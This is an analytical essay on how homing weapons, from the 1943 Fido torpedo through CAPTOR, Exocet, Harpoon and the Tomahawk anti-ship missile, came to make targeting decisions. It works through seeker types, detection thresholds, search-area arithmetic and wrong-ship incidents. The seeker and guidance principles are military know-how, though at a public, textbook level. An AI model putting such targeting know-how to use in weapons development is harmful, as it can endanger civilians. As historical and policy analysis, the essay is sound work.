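# How Homing Weapons Took Over Targeting Decisions, and What This Suggests for Delegation to AI Agents

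## What a seeker does and which decisions it can take over

A homing weapon is a missile, torpedo, bomb or drone that carries its own sensor to steer itself onto a target. An ordinary rocket cannot correct its course after launch, so wind or poor aim can make it miss. A ballistic missile that tracks its own movement can reach known coordinates, but it does badly against a ship or aircraft that turns after the launch. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), a primer on missile guidance, explains that homing deals with this problem because the sensor's view of the target improves as the weapon gets closer. The sensor and the small computer that reads it make up the seeker, which usually sits in the weapon's nose.

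The first homing weapons to see combat, in 1943, were torpedoes that steered toward the noise of a ship or submarine. Since then, weapon by weapon, seekers have taken over judgements that a gunner or pilot used to make about which object to hit, whether it is the right one, and when to strike. Each step was small and usually had a sound military reason, such as letting a pilot turn away after firing or reaching a ship beyond the horizon. Together, these steps may have transferred targeting decisions to weapons without anyone deciding that this should happen.

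One view is that each accepted weapon made the next look ordinary, and human oversight wore away without anyone choosing to give it up. The International Committee of the Red Cross raises a related worry, mainly about present trends, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It warns that the rapid adoption of AI in targeting and the spread of offensive weapons that pick their own targets risk eroding the limits that militaries now observe. The other view is that people kept the decisions that matter. Scharre and Horowitz go further in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) and argue that guided weapons gave people more control over force, since a crew that can hit one building no longer has to bomb the city around it.

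A seeker applies a rule that an engineer wrote and an operator switched on. It does not weigh options as an officer does, and the ICRC insists that the decision to launch is always a human one. Still, a decision has passed to the weapon when its outcome depends on what the sensor detects after the last person has given up control.

### One attack, from first contact to impact

Militaries break an attack into a chain of steps, which *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) calls the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain. In a hypothetical attack at sea, a patrol aircraft finds a radar contact 200 kilometres from a friendly frigate. The frigate's crew identifies the contact as an enemy destroyer because its course, speed and radar emissions fit those of one. Two other vessels are nearby, and the captain chooses the destroyer as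 the target. The frigate fires a missile, which flies on autopilot toward the destroyer's expected position. Near there, the seeker switches on, picks up a ship and homes on it. The missile then hits unless something stops the attack, such as an abort message from the frigate, if the missile has a radio link, or a software rule that sends the missile into the sea when it finds no target.

The target moves while the missile is in flight. At 800 kilometres an hour, the missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. A destroyer making 30 knots can cover about 14 kilometres in that time, in any direction, so when the seeker switches on, the ship may be anywhere in a circle of roughly 600 square kilometres. If the aircraft's report was already half an hour old when the captain fired, the circle grows to about 5,500 square kilometres. The other two vessels have moved as well.

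The part of the flight that the seeker guides can be very short. Palumbo divides a typical long-range missile's flight into boost, midcourse and terminal phases. The seeker guides the missile in the terminal phase, which Palumbo says begins anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact.

### How the seeker works

What a seeker can pick out depends first on its sensor. Six kinds matter most:

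- An acoustic seeker uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of propellers and machinery.
- An active radar seeker sends out its own radio pulses and reads the echo.
- An anti-radar seeker sends out nothing and steers toward the transmissions of a working radar.
- A heat seeker picks up the infrared glow of an engine, an exhaust or a warm hull.
- A laser-spot seeker steers toward the patch of laser light that a soldier or aircraft is shining on the target.
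- A camera seeker looks for a shape or pattern in an image.

Unlike the other seekers, a laser-spot seeker needs someone to hold a beam on the target. Palumbo notes that with any weapon that depends on an outside beam, whoever points the beam largely selects the target. An active radar seeker needs no outside beam, so the missile can guide itself once the seeker has locked on.

Every sensor also picks up things that are not targets. Waves return radar echoes, whales make noise, and sunlit rocks are warm. The computer therefore needs a detection threshold, which sets how strong a signal must be, and how closely it must match a target profile, to count as a target. The target profile is the stored signature of the thing the weapon is meant to hit. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises new weapons, defines the profile more broadly as the set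 of conditions under which a system will apply force. Its simplest example is a mine with no electronics. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. The anti-personnel mine is designed for use against soldiers, but a farmer can also set it off. A farmer on foot is too light to set off the anti-vehicle mine, but a tractor is heavy enough.

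What a profile covers nearly always differs from what its users want to hit. In the ship attack, a profile that accepts any large radar echo covers both the destroyer and a tanker. A narrower profile, such as one for the echo of a single class of destroyer, excludes the tanker but may also reject the destroyer when it is end-on to the seeker.

Once the seeker has a match, it applies a tracking gate. The computer predicts where the target will appear next, or when in its scan, and ignores everything else. Electronics For You describes heat seekers whose detectors switch on only around the predicted moment, which shuts out clutter, false targets and many decoys. If the seeker has locked onto a tanker by mistake, the gate will tend to shut out the intended destroyer too.

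Steering comes last. A filter smooths the noisy measurements into an estimate of the target's position and motion, and a guidance law turns that estimate into commands for the fins. Proportional navigation, one of the oldest and most widely used of these laws, applies a rule sailors know, that two ships will collide if one stays on the same bearing from the other while the distance shrinks. The missile therefore turns in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is swinging, until the line stops swinging. The filter and the guidance law can both work perfectly even when the missile is tracking an object that nobody meant to hit.

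### Five decisions, and who makes them

An attack like the captain's contains five decisions, and each can sit with a person or with the weapon.

| Decision | With the operator | With the weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which class of thing it may hit | The captain loads a profile for enemy destroyers | The software forms or changes its own profile in flight |
| Which individual object | The captain picks one of three contacts and the seeker already holds it | The seeker takes the first match it meets in its search area |
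| Whether it is truly the target | An officer checks a picture that the missile sends back | The computer compares the echo with the profile |
| When to strike | The captain fires, and impact follows at a time the captain can work out | The missile circles until something matches |
| Whether to call the attack off | The frigate sends an abort message | The software ends the attack if nothing matches in time |

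The first row is the exception, because in practice people have kept that decision. Often an engineer or an intelligence officer fixed the profile months or years earlier, rather than anyone on the frigate. Article 36 treats software that creates its own profiles as a future possibility, and wants states to ban it.

The other four decisions can each pass to the weapon separately, so a single label such as "autonomous" gives little information about it. Scharre and Horowitz likewise argue that one has to ask which task the machine performs without a person. A decision that stays with the operator sometimes amounts to little, because a computer has prepared the evidence. In air combat beyond visual range, as Scharre and Horowitz describe it, the pilot has no image of the other aircraft and judges from radar data, altitude, speed, the signals that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves,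 and a sense of the overall situation.

The third decision can also be harder than the comparison with a profile makes it look, because a profile holds only what the sensor can measure. *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview on ChinaTalk, describes a missile that flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. The radar may be on the roof of a school or a hospital, and its signal would not show that.

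Many homing weapons cannot be called off after launch. Lipton (2023), reporting for the *New York Times*, quotes Scharre's comparison of such a munition to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". Some newer cruise missiles do have a radio link through which an operator can redirect them. Nobody could call back an arrow either, and Scharre and Horowitz point out that people could abort a shot in flight only once they had guided weapons with radio links. Homing weapons that cannot be recalled differ from earlier projectiles because they can also turn toward something else.

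### Lock-on before launch and after it

The operator's share of the second decision depends mostly on when the seeker locks on to its target. With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already tracking the chosen object, and the operator can check what it is tracking before firing. The weapon then follows that object. It may lose the target or be diverted by a decoy, but the operator has not delegated the choice of target to it.

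With lock-on after launch, the operator fires first and the seeker finds a target later, usually out of the operator's sight. Operators use it mostly for range, since a small seeker cannot detect a ship 200 kilometres away. In the air-to-air version that Scharre and Horowitz describe, the missile has no data on the particular aircraft it is meant to hit. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and looks for anything that fits its parameters.

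The captain in the example wants to hit a particular destroyer but cannot specify that individual ship to the missile. The captain can only enter a location, a search area around it and a target profile. Article 36 distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when", as a gunner does with a shell, and applying it to a "what", where the sensor determines the time and place. According to the ICRC (2026), the user of a weapon that works from general profiles cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

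Scharre and Horowitz think this misdescribes most lock-on after launch, because crews fire at a target they have already found. They choose the moment, direction and switch-on point so that only that target is in the seeker's field of view when it turns on. If the destroyer is alone on 600 square kilometres of water, a crew that chooses the area has also chosen the ship.

That seems right, but the captain's control then depends on the sea being empty of other ships and the report being recent, and neither is a property of the missile. If a tanker sails into the circle, or the report gets half an hour older, the same missile with the same software is choosing between ships.

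### Missed targets and false ones

Engineers also can't solve this problem by making the seeker stricter, because a stricter seeker misses more real targets. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) calculated this tradeoff in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* for a munition that flies over a strip of ground and attacks the first object it accepts as a target. In their first example, the strip holds one real target and, on average, 25 objects that could be mistaken for one.

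A seeker accepts the real target with probability *p* when it meets it, and accepts a false target with probability *f* when it meets one. Lowering the threshold raises both. For the fairly good sensor in the example, *f* = *p* / (100 − 99*p*). The munition can attack only once, so it can hit the real target only if it hasn't already attacked a false one. The chance that it hits the real target is *p* × (1 − e^(−25*f*)) / (25*f*).

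The first two rows below are results that Kish and colleagues report. The last two put other values into their formulas.

| Setting | Hits the real target | Hits a false one | Attacks nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, *p* = 0.563 | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Best for hitting the target, *p* = 0.723 | 54% | 32% | 15% |
| Loose, *p* = 0.9 | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| *p* = 0.723, half the search area | 62% | 18% | 20% |

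In the second row, the seeker rejects more than 97 of every 100 false objects, but it encounters so many that it still attacks one about a third of the time. Loosening the threshold further makes the results worse. In the third row, the munition is almost certain to attack something, and it usually attacks a false object.

The strict setting is the best available if false attacks may not exceed 20 percent. It lowers the success rate by about five percentage points and the error rate by about twelve. Sensor data can't settle whether that trade is worthwhile, and the paper leaves the choice of ceiling to "the designer or mission planner". That person may therefore have decided how much certainty an attack requires long before it takes place.

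Kish and colleagues also let the threshold vary during the flight. With no limit on false attacks, the best policy starts strict and loosens steadily. Near the end, the munition accepts practically anything as a target because it gives up little by attacking then, a tactic they call "go for broke". Varying the threshold gained at most 3.4 percent over a fixed one, so a designer could reasonably keep it fixed.

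The last row matters most for weapons that search. Halving the search area cuts false attacks nearly in half and increases hits, with no change to the seeker, provided the target is in the remaining half. This simple model assumes stationary targets and randomly scattered false ones, and conditions on real seas and battlefields are more difficult. Still, it suggests that the size of the search area deserves as much attention as the quality of the sensor.

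### Three labels

A fire-and-forget weapon needs no further guidance from the operator once fired. The US Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines the other two labels. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

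Fire-and-forget describes what happens after launch, while the US terms depend on who selected the target. A missile can be both fire-and-forget and semi-autonomous, as most homing missiles are. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons able to operate with full autonomy count as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The captain's missile would be semi-autonomous if fired at a destroyer alone on the water, but the same missile running the same code would be autonomous if sent to search a shipping lane for anything that fits its target profile.

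## Acoustic torpedoes, 1943 to the CAPTOR mine

Aircraft were bad at sinking submarines in the first years of the Second World War. A U-boat could dive when its lookouts saw an aircraft coming, and the aircrew then had to guess where to drop depth charges. Through 1941, submarines sank more than 170,000 tons of Allied shipping a month on average. Late that year the US Navy asked government scientists whether they could build a small torpedo that an aircraft could drop and that would steer itself toward a submerged submarine. Sound was the obvious signal, since almost nothing else carries far under water.

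The result was the Mk 24, nicknamed Fido. According to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, the project took 17 months from first idea to first sinking. By Work's account, the Mk 24 was the first mass-produced American weapon that carried out part of an attack on its own. The Navy called it a mine to hide what it was. Naval officers and engineers therefore accepted this first transfer of a targeting decision in secret, under heavy losses, and hardly anyone outside was in a position to object.

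### How Fido found a submarine

The Mk 24 was a stubby torpedo, 84 inches long, with 92 pounds of explosive and an electric motor that drove it at 12 knots. A typical U-boat made less than 8 knots submerged but nearly 18 on the surface, so the torpedo could catch only a boat that had dived.

An attack began when an aircrew found a U-boat and watched it dive. They dropped the torpedo near the spot from 200 to 300 feet. It settled at a preset depth and ran in a circle until its hydrophones (underwater microphones) picked up a strong enough noise.

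The torpedo had four hydrophones around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. Its body blocked sound, so the right hydrophone picked up little of a noise coming from the left. A circuit amplified the left and right signals, subtracted one from the other, and turned the rudder toward the louder side by an amount that depended on the difference. As the torpedo turned to face the noise, the two signals evened out and the rudder straightened. The top and bottom hydrophones steered it up and down in the same way, and a depth gauge and a pendulum kept it level until there was a noise to follow.

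This circuit's target profile was any noise of about the right pitch above a certain loudness, so the circuit could not distinguish a U-boat from an Allied destroyer or submarine.

### Limits of depth and place

The designers protected friendly ships with the depth gauge instead. If the torpedo rose above about 40 feet, the depth control took over from the hydrophones and brought it back down. This kept the torpedo from hitting surface ships, but it also meant the torpedo couldn't hit surfaced U-boats.

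The same gauge could also keep a torpedo from going too deep. The Mk 27, a version of Fido that American submarines fired at the escort ships hunting them, had a floor where Fido had a ceiling, so it could not dive onto the submarine that had launched it. Crews fired 106 of them at escorts, sinking 24 ships and damaging nine. The two torpedoes had nearly the same homing system, and the Mk 27 attacked ships instead of submarines because someone had changed the depths at which it could attack.

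Range also limited the Mk 24. In ten minutes at 12 knots it travelled about 3.7 kilometres, so even if it had run straight it could have reached no more than about 43 square kilometres of sea. Allied aircrews also had orders not to drop homing torpedoes when they were working with surface ships against a submarine.

These limits could stand in for recognition because depth and distance separated friend from enemy fairly well in the Atlantic of 1943, and a simple instrument could measure depth, while none could detect nationality. But the ceiling did not protect a submerged Allied submarine, whose safety depended entirely on the aircrew knowing it was there. The Naval Submarine League also records that a Fido once chased HMS *Biter*, a British escort carrier. A torpedo below the 40-foot ceiling could still follow a ship's noise, though it should not have been able to climb to the hull.

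The first success came on 14 May 1943, when an American Catalina flying boat sank U-640, though some historians identify the boat as U-657. A US Navy study of August 1946 put the wartime total at 340 torpedoes dropped, 204 of them against submarines. These sank 37 submarines and damaged 18. About 18 percent of the torpedoes aimed at submarines sank one, compared with 9.5 percent for depth charges dropped from aircraft.

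Aircrews dropped the other 136 torpedoes on something other than a submarine, probably a false contact in most cases. If so, people made the most common mistake with Fido before the torpedo entered the water, and the seeker could not correct it.

### The German torpedo

Germany's main homing torpedo, the G7es, went into large-scale use in September 1943. U-boat crews called it the T5, and the British called it the Gnat. Its chief purpose was to let a U-boat hit back at convoy escorts. An escort charging toward a U-boat shows only its narrow bow, so a torpedo that runs straight is very likely to miss. The G7es steered toward the sound of a ship, and an escort moving fast was easier for it to find because it made more noise.

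*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US naval analysis from just after the war, describes how the torpedo worked. The crew fired it on a collision course, like an ordinary torpedo. It had two hydrophones in its nose, one angled to each side, which could not affect the steering for the first 500 metres. After that, they fed an amplifier that switched between them 108 times a second. When the noise on one side was louder by two or three decibels, the rudder went hard over to that side and stayed there until the other side was louder, so the torpedo weaved toward the target's propellers.

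According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the G7es torpedo was meant to home on the propeller noise of an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots. In practice, merchant ships also fit this profile, and they took 19 of the 51 hits that American analysts thought were probably from the G7es. Some escorts fell outside the profile. A ship that slowed from 15 knots to 7 cut the distance at which the torpedo could home on it to about a fifth, and a ship making more than 20 knots could usually outrun the torpedo.

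Allied crews soon found a cheaper countermeasure. They towed parallel steel bars or pipes that clattered together in the water about 200 yards astern. At the frequency the torpedo used, one American model was about 30 decibels louder than a destroyer escort, or a thousand times as powerful. The torpedo steered toward the louder noise, as designed, and circled the pipes. The device gave good protection in trials with captured torpedoes in October 1944.

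The U-boat command responded with an order, translated as the U-boat Archive's *Current Order No. 65 of October 1944* (1944). A commander with good reason to suspect a decoy should fire another type of torpedo if conditions suited it. Otherwise it was "better to fire a T V than not to fire at all". The command knew that the seeker might well home on the wrong object and preferred that risk to holding fire.

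### What the crews gave up

A U-boat crew could do even less than an aircrew to check what their torpedo was following. The safety measures for the G7es were again limits that people set. The firing tables required enough distance that the target's propellers would still be at least 200 metres ahead of the torpedo when its hydrophones took over. By then the seeker had a loud target in front of it, and the U-boat was 500 metres behind.

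The U-boat Archive's *Current Order No. 63 of November 43* (1943) forbade crews to fire at other U-boats unless they had definitely identified them as enemy craft. At night, each boat was to keep a bow tube and a stern tube ready, loaded with homing torpedoes if possible. The officer of the watch could now give permission to shoot, though the commander kept full responsibility. If the commander was not on the bridge, the officer had to order a crash dive straight after firing.

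The stated aim was to use every chance, even when an enemy surprised the boat. A torpedo that corrects its own aim suits a hurried shot by a less experienced officer, so here a homing weapon moved a decision from one person to another as well as from a person to a machine. The shift to machines gets most of the attention, but the shift between people may matter as much for oversight.

Crews also often could not see the result, because a submerged crew could only count explosions. After the first big battle, around convoys ONS 18 and ON 202, the Germans claimed 12 escorts sunk. The true number was three, and homing torpedoes accounted for at least two of them. According to British intelligence, in the U-boat Archive's *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a G7es that had hit nothing could be set off by a ship's wake, a rough sea, a nearby depth charge or its own unsteady sinking at the end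 of its run. These explosions probably explain part of the error, and because of them the U-boat command was judging a new weapon on reports that its own crews could not verify.

According to NavWeaps, German forces used about 640 of these torpedoes during the war. The highest estimate of ships sunk is 77, which would be about one for every eight torpedoes.

### Suspected hits on the firing submarine

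The torpedo could also turn back toward the U-boat that fired it. It had one setting for targets approaching the U-boat and another for targets moving away. On the setting for approaching targets, a torpedo that lost the noise circled tightly until it picked up a noise again. The November 1943 order seems to have made this the standard setting for the tubes that crews kept ready at night. The 500-metre run protected the U-boat at the start, but a torpedo that circled long enough could end up pointing at the U-boat with its hydrophones on.

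It is hard to say how often this happened, because a submarine that sinks itself leaves no attacker to report it and usually no survivors. The best evidence comes from U-862, whose crew lived to describe crash-diving to escape one of their own homing torpedoes. U-972 may have sunk after its own torpedo hit it, but nobody has confirmed this. The U-boat command took the danger seriously enough to order crews to dive to 60 metres and keep completely silent after firing.

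U-377 shows how weak such evidence can be. In January 1944 it reported an attack with homing torpedoes and was never heard from again. German stations picked up garbled, unsigned distress messages at about that time, and for decades historians generally accepted that one of the boat's own torpedoes had sunk it. More recent research points to two British warships, HMS *Wanderer* and HMS *Glenarm*, which attacked a submarine two days later and about 220 nautical miles away, where U-377 would have been had it kept to its ordered course and speed. A torpedo specialist has suggested only that a circling torpedo could also have sunk U-869, with the intended target miles away and no witnesses.

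So there is good evidence that the torpedoes could turn on the boats that fired them, but weak evidence that they sank any. Some of the boats that went missing may have been sunk this way, but people also tend to reach for this explanation because it fits any loss that no enemy claimed.

### A mine that fires a torpedo

After the war, homing became normal for torpedoes. The Naval Submarine League counts only one new US torpedo since 1944 that did not home, and that one was steered by wire. The radar-guided Bat glide bomb had already brought homing to air attacks on ships in 1945. But with all of these weapons, a crew still found the target first and fired within minutes.

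CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, removed the need for anyone to know that a submarine was there before a torpedo attacked it. CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo") was a deep-water mine, anchored to the sea floor, with a homing torpedo inside and a sonar system that pointed upward. Once a crew had laid and activated it, they could leave. The sonar system filtered out surface ships and checked other sounds against the signature of a hostile submarine, which in practice meant a Soviet one. On a match, the mine released the torpedo to home on the submarine and sink it.

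CAPTOR was a large step beyond Fido, whose crew chose the moment of attack to within about ten minutes. A CAPTOR crew chose a place and an acoustic signature, and the enemy captain's route then determined whether and when an attack happened. For this reason Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, classes CAPTOR as an autonomous weapon, while he treats Fido as a weapon that homes on a target a person has selected.

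He records no controversy over the CAPTOR mine. He considers the risk very low because there were no civilian objects deep under water for it to hit, it responded to one kind of acoustic signature and not to surface ships, and friendly and allied submarines would know where the minefields were and stay away. These reasons also suggest why there would have been little controversy.

The signature check was the only safeguard inside the weapon that could tell one submarine from another, and it was a real advance on Fido, whose circuit responded to anything loud enough. The other safeguards still worked by limiting depth and place, and they depended on people behaving as planned. An allied captain needed an up-to-date chart and had to navigate well, and a submarine from a neutral navy would have had no chart of the minefield. Work is also looking back as a defence official who favours weapons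 of this kind. His argument is still sound for the deep ocean, but it would not carry over to a busy port.

### Which decisions moved

Throughout this period, people still chose the class of target. Engineers set the pitch and loudness, or later the acoustic signature, and the depth limits.

In 1943, at least part of the choice of which individual object to attack passed to the weapon. A Fido crew meant to hit the submarine they had just seen, but like the captain firing at the destroyer, they could choose only where to send the torpedo and had to rely on there being nothing else there for it to follow. With CAPTOR, the whole choice passed to the weapon, because the crew that laid it had no particular submarine in mind.

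Aircrews and U-boat officers judged whether an object was truly the target before they released a torpedo, and nothing checked that judgement afterwards. In 1979, CAPTOR's sonar system took over the check. This also changed the timing of the strike, which had followed a crew's decision by minutes but now depended on when a submarine arrived.

The power to call off an attack did not move, since crews had no such power over depth charges or straight-running torpedoes either.

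## Anti-ship missiles that search for a ship

A depth limit kept Fido away from friendly ships, but a missile meant for surface ships can't use one. Destroyers, tankers and ferries all return a radar echo, and a large merchant ship can easily return a stronger one than a warship. Early anti-ship missiles mostly avoided hitting the wrong ship because they searched only briefly and over a small area.

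### From the Bat to the Exocet

In 1945, US Navy patrol aircraft began dropping the Bat, a glide bomb with a radar in its nose, on Japanese shipping. An operator on the aircraft watched the radar echoes, chose one, and released the bomb once the radar was tracking it. The bomb then steered itself to the ship. Work calls the Bat the first autonomous radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb to see combat, but he also lists it among the weapons that home on a target a person has selected. Because the operator had to choose the ship before release, the crew had to fly close enough for a small radar to pick it out, and near a coast the echo from the land could drown out the ship's.

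The Exocet, a French missile of the 1970s, locks onto its target only after launch. The ship or aircraft that fires it measures the target's bearing and distance with its own radar and loads them into the missile. The missile flies a few metres above the waves with its radar off, because the signal would warn anyone listening. About ten kilometres from the target's expected position, the radar switches on, scans a window of distances and angles around that position, and locks onto an echo strong enough to be a ship. The missile hits about half a minute later.

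The Exocet therefore locks on after launch, whereas the Bat locked on before. The aircraft can turn for home immediately, but if two ships are in the search window, the missile may attack the one the pilot didn't pick.

The American Harpoon, which became operational in 1977, works in much the same way. Holland explains in *Outlaw Shark The Beginning of Third Party Targeting at Sea* that crews gave the missile only a bearing for short shots, and a bearing and a distance for longer ones. If the missile had a distance, it could leave its radar off until it was close to the target. If it had only a bearing, it had to switch the radar on early and search along the whole line, so any ship on that line could become the target.

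Holland, a retired rear admiral, writes that the Harpoon concept relied on a short flight. The missile arrived before the target had moved far from its reported position, so it usually found the ship the crew had chosen, and its seeker did not need to recognise types of ship.

### How the search area grows with range

In the hypothetical frigate attack, the destroyer could be anywhere in a circle by the time the missile arrived, and the area of that circle grows with the square of the range. If the destroyer can make 30 knots and the missile flies at 480 knots, about the real speed of the American missiles, then with *R* nautical miles to go the circle has a radius of *R*/16 and an area of π(*R*/16)².

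*Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a 1981 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, gives the Harpoon a range of about 60 nautical miles. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), a longer-range missile the Navy was developing, is listed at about 250. The table uses those ranges and assumes one neutral ship per 100 square nautical miles, scattered at random. The last column shows how often the missile would hit the right ship if it were equally likely to accept any ship in the circle.

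| Shot | Area where the target may be (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships expected there | Chance of hitting the right ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 miles, fresh report | 44 | 0.4 | 81% |
| 250 miles, fresh report | 767 | 7.7 | 13% |
| 60 miles, report 20 minutes old | 594 | 5.9 | 17% |
| 250 miles, report 20 minutes old | 2,063 | 20.6 | 5% |

The area grows with the square of the distance, so roughly four times the range gives about 17 times the area. Even with an identical seeker, a missile that usually hits the right ship in the first row would usually hit a bystander in the second.

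In the third row, a Harpoon fired at its full range on a report 20 minutes old is nearly as likely to hit a bystander as a TASM fired on a fresh report. A ship's own radar gives a fresh position, but it reaches only to the horizon, which Holland puts at about 30 nautical miles for a large warship and 10 for a submarine. Beyond that, somebody else has to find the target and pass on its position, which takes time.

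The model is crude. Crews usually know a target's heading, which shrinks the circle, and one neutral ship per 100 square miles is heavy traffic. A real seeker also takes ships in the order it detects them. These factors change the percentages a good deal, but not how quickly the problem grows with distance and delay.

### A missile built to search

The Navy wanted the extra range because Soviet ships with long-range missiles had appeared in the Mediterranean in 1971, and American officers worried about their own aircraft carriers. Holland writes that TASM's planned range was at first 140 nautical miles. Soviet missiles could reach 250, so Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the cruise missile project, had TASM's range raised to more than 300.

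At that distance, the target might well be far from its reported position by the time the missile arrived. Locke based his approach to this problem on the American scout bombers at the Battle of Midway in 1942. In 1975, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University turned the idea into search patterns that a missile could fly by itself.

The crew entered a bearing and an estimated distance. As Work describes the attack, the missile flew to that point and, if it found no target there, began a radar search pattern covering the area the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a directory entry on the missile family, describes a winding flight path on which TASM first listened for enemy radar transmissions and then used its own radar, the same as the Harpoon's, to lock onto what it had found.

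In a test flight in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles toward the target, then another 173 searching before it found a ship 240 miles from the launch point. Holland calls this the first flight by a long-range anti-ship cruise missile with no link to a controller. The search took up half the flight and gave the ship more time to move. At 480 knots, the whole flight would have lasted about 43 minutes, long enough for a 30-knot ship to move nearly 22 miles.

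The US Navy could have kept a person involved. According to *Tomahawk Part 2*, an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the Soviet navy solved the same problem with aircraft that spotted targets and sent updates to the missile in flight. American submarine doctrine ruled this out, apparently because submarines were supposed to stay silent and hidden. So a rule about radio silence left the choice of individual ship to TASM, and no one seems to have argued that a missile would choose better than an officer.

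The Navy focused on improving the information crews had before launch. In exercises called Outlaw Shark, it combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and listening stations into one picture of the shipping in an area. A crew could then plan a flight path likely to meet the target and unlikely to meet a merchant ship. Analysts could sometimes name the ship, because small differences between radar sets let them match a transmission to a particular hull. People still did most of the recognising, but before launch and from reports that were getting old.

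TASM itself recognised targets using a receiver for enemy radars. This was an improvement on a seeker that accepts any large echo, because a tanker does not carry a Soviet warship's radar. The receiver worked only if the target was transmitting, though Naval Gazing points out that ships tend to switch their radars on when they detect an incoming missile. The blog also mentions reports that the receiver could recognise only one type of radar, carried by a class of helicopter carrier of which the Soviet Union built two. If so, it could recognise far fewer ships than the Navy wanted the missile to attack, and TASM would have had to attack most ships based on their echo alone.

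### Poor results and a late withdrawal

The weaknesses were clear before the missile entered service. GAO reported in 1981 that the Navy's evaluation of tests and exercises from 1978 had found its ability to detect, identify and target ships beyond the horizon "seriously limited", and identification especially weak. The testing had no specific criteria for success. Nobody had officially approved the need for the missile, and each one would cost about $4.4 million, compared with $886,000 for a Harpoon. GAO wanted the Navy to set test criteria and try the system in realistic conditions. TASM went to sea on a destroyer in October 1982.

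*Before and After Outlaw Shark*, by Hess and Holland, reports that in exercises in the 1970s and early 1980s, sensors did not report all the other ships near the target, any of which might draw the missile away. Reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive, which is the delay in the table above. Crews got new positions once or at most twice an hour, too rarely to be sure that two successive reports were of the same ship. Neither author opposed the programme, and Hess was a Navy representative on the committee that set requirements for surveillance satellites.

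Naval Gazing, which draws on the historian Norman Friedman, gives the results of one simulation from the 1980s. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 hit the intended target, or 12 percent, while the Navy's goal was 90 percent. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing.

How badly the missiles did depends on what the commander had decided to hit. They failed about seven times in eight if the target was one particular cruiser, but half of them succeeded if any enemy warship would do, which the blog describes as not bad at all. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, and that is harder to excuse.

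The US Navy removed every TASM from its warships in 1994, according to *Tomahawk*, a missile profile from the Washington think tank CSIS. A U.S. Naval Institute article on the history of the Tomahawk attributes this to the difficulty of targeting. The fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a long way while a subsonic missile was in flight.

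That is surely part of the reason, but the dates don't fit well. The Navy deployed TASM when its targeting was at its worst. By the later 1980s, according to Hess and Holland, new satellites were reporting friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown ships, and the reports reached crews within seconds. By the time the fleet had all of this equipment, the Soviet navy had cut back its surface deployments and most Tomahawks had become land-attack missiles. The land-attack version had also just performed very well in Iraq in 1991. *The Dawn of Cruise Missile Diplomacy* (Sparks, 1997), a Navy lieutenant's thesis, records a plan to rebuild 1,253 older Tomahawks, including TASMs, as a newer model.

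So the Navy accepted the risk of hitting the wrong ship for about a decade while it had an enemy fleet to worry about, and gave the missile up once it no longer faced such a fleet and had a better use for the airframes. Doubts about identification made TASM easy to give up, but they had not stopped the Navy from deploying it. TASM is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than LOCAAS, a small search missile that the Pentagon never fielded because its leaders feared unintended engagements.

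### Four wrong ships

Nobody ever fired a TASM in combat, so it never sank a neutral ship. The best-known cases of anti-ship missiles hitting the wrong ship involve shorter-ranged missiles, which look fairly safe by the calculation above.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a large radar contact north-east of the islands. The pilots were looking for a British aircraft carrier but could see the target only as a radar echo. In the British account, warships nearby fired chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that return a strong echo, and the missiles turned toward it. They flew through the chaff, and their radars then picked up the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship carrying helicopters and stores. The ship had no chaff of its own, and twelve men died in the attack.

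The chaff protected the warships as intended. The missiles lost the ship they were tracking, and their seekers locked onto the next target they found, the *Atlantic Conveyor*. She was a British supply ship in a war zone, so Argentina had no reason to regret the hit, but neither pilot had chosen her as a target.

In peacetime, in December 1988, a US Navy fighter fired a Harpoon at a practice target on a missile range off Kauai, Hawaii, and hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* instead. The Navy had put out a warning to shipping, but the freighter had left port before the warning reached it and had sailed into the range. The fighter's crew fired in the mistaken belief that the target was the only ship there. The missile's seeker found two ships and locked onto the freighter. Although the missile carried a dummy warhead, it killed a member of the freighter's crew.

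On 1 July 2016, a petty officer on a Taiwanese patrol ship in port accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, while running through a firing drill on a live console. According to Taiwan's navy, he had left the console in combat mode instead of training mode. The missile flew about 75 kilometres out to sea and went through a fishing boat without exploding, killing the captain and injuring three of the crew. The seeker could not detect that the launch was a mistake, and the fishing boat's echo was enough for it to home on.

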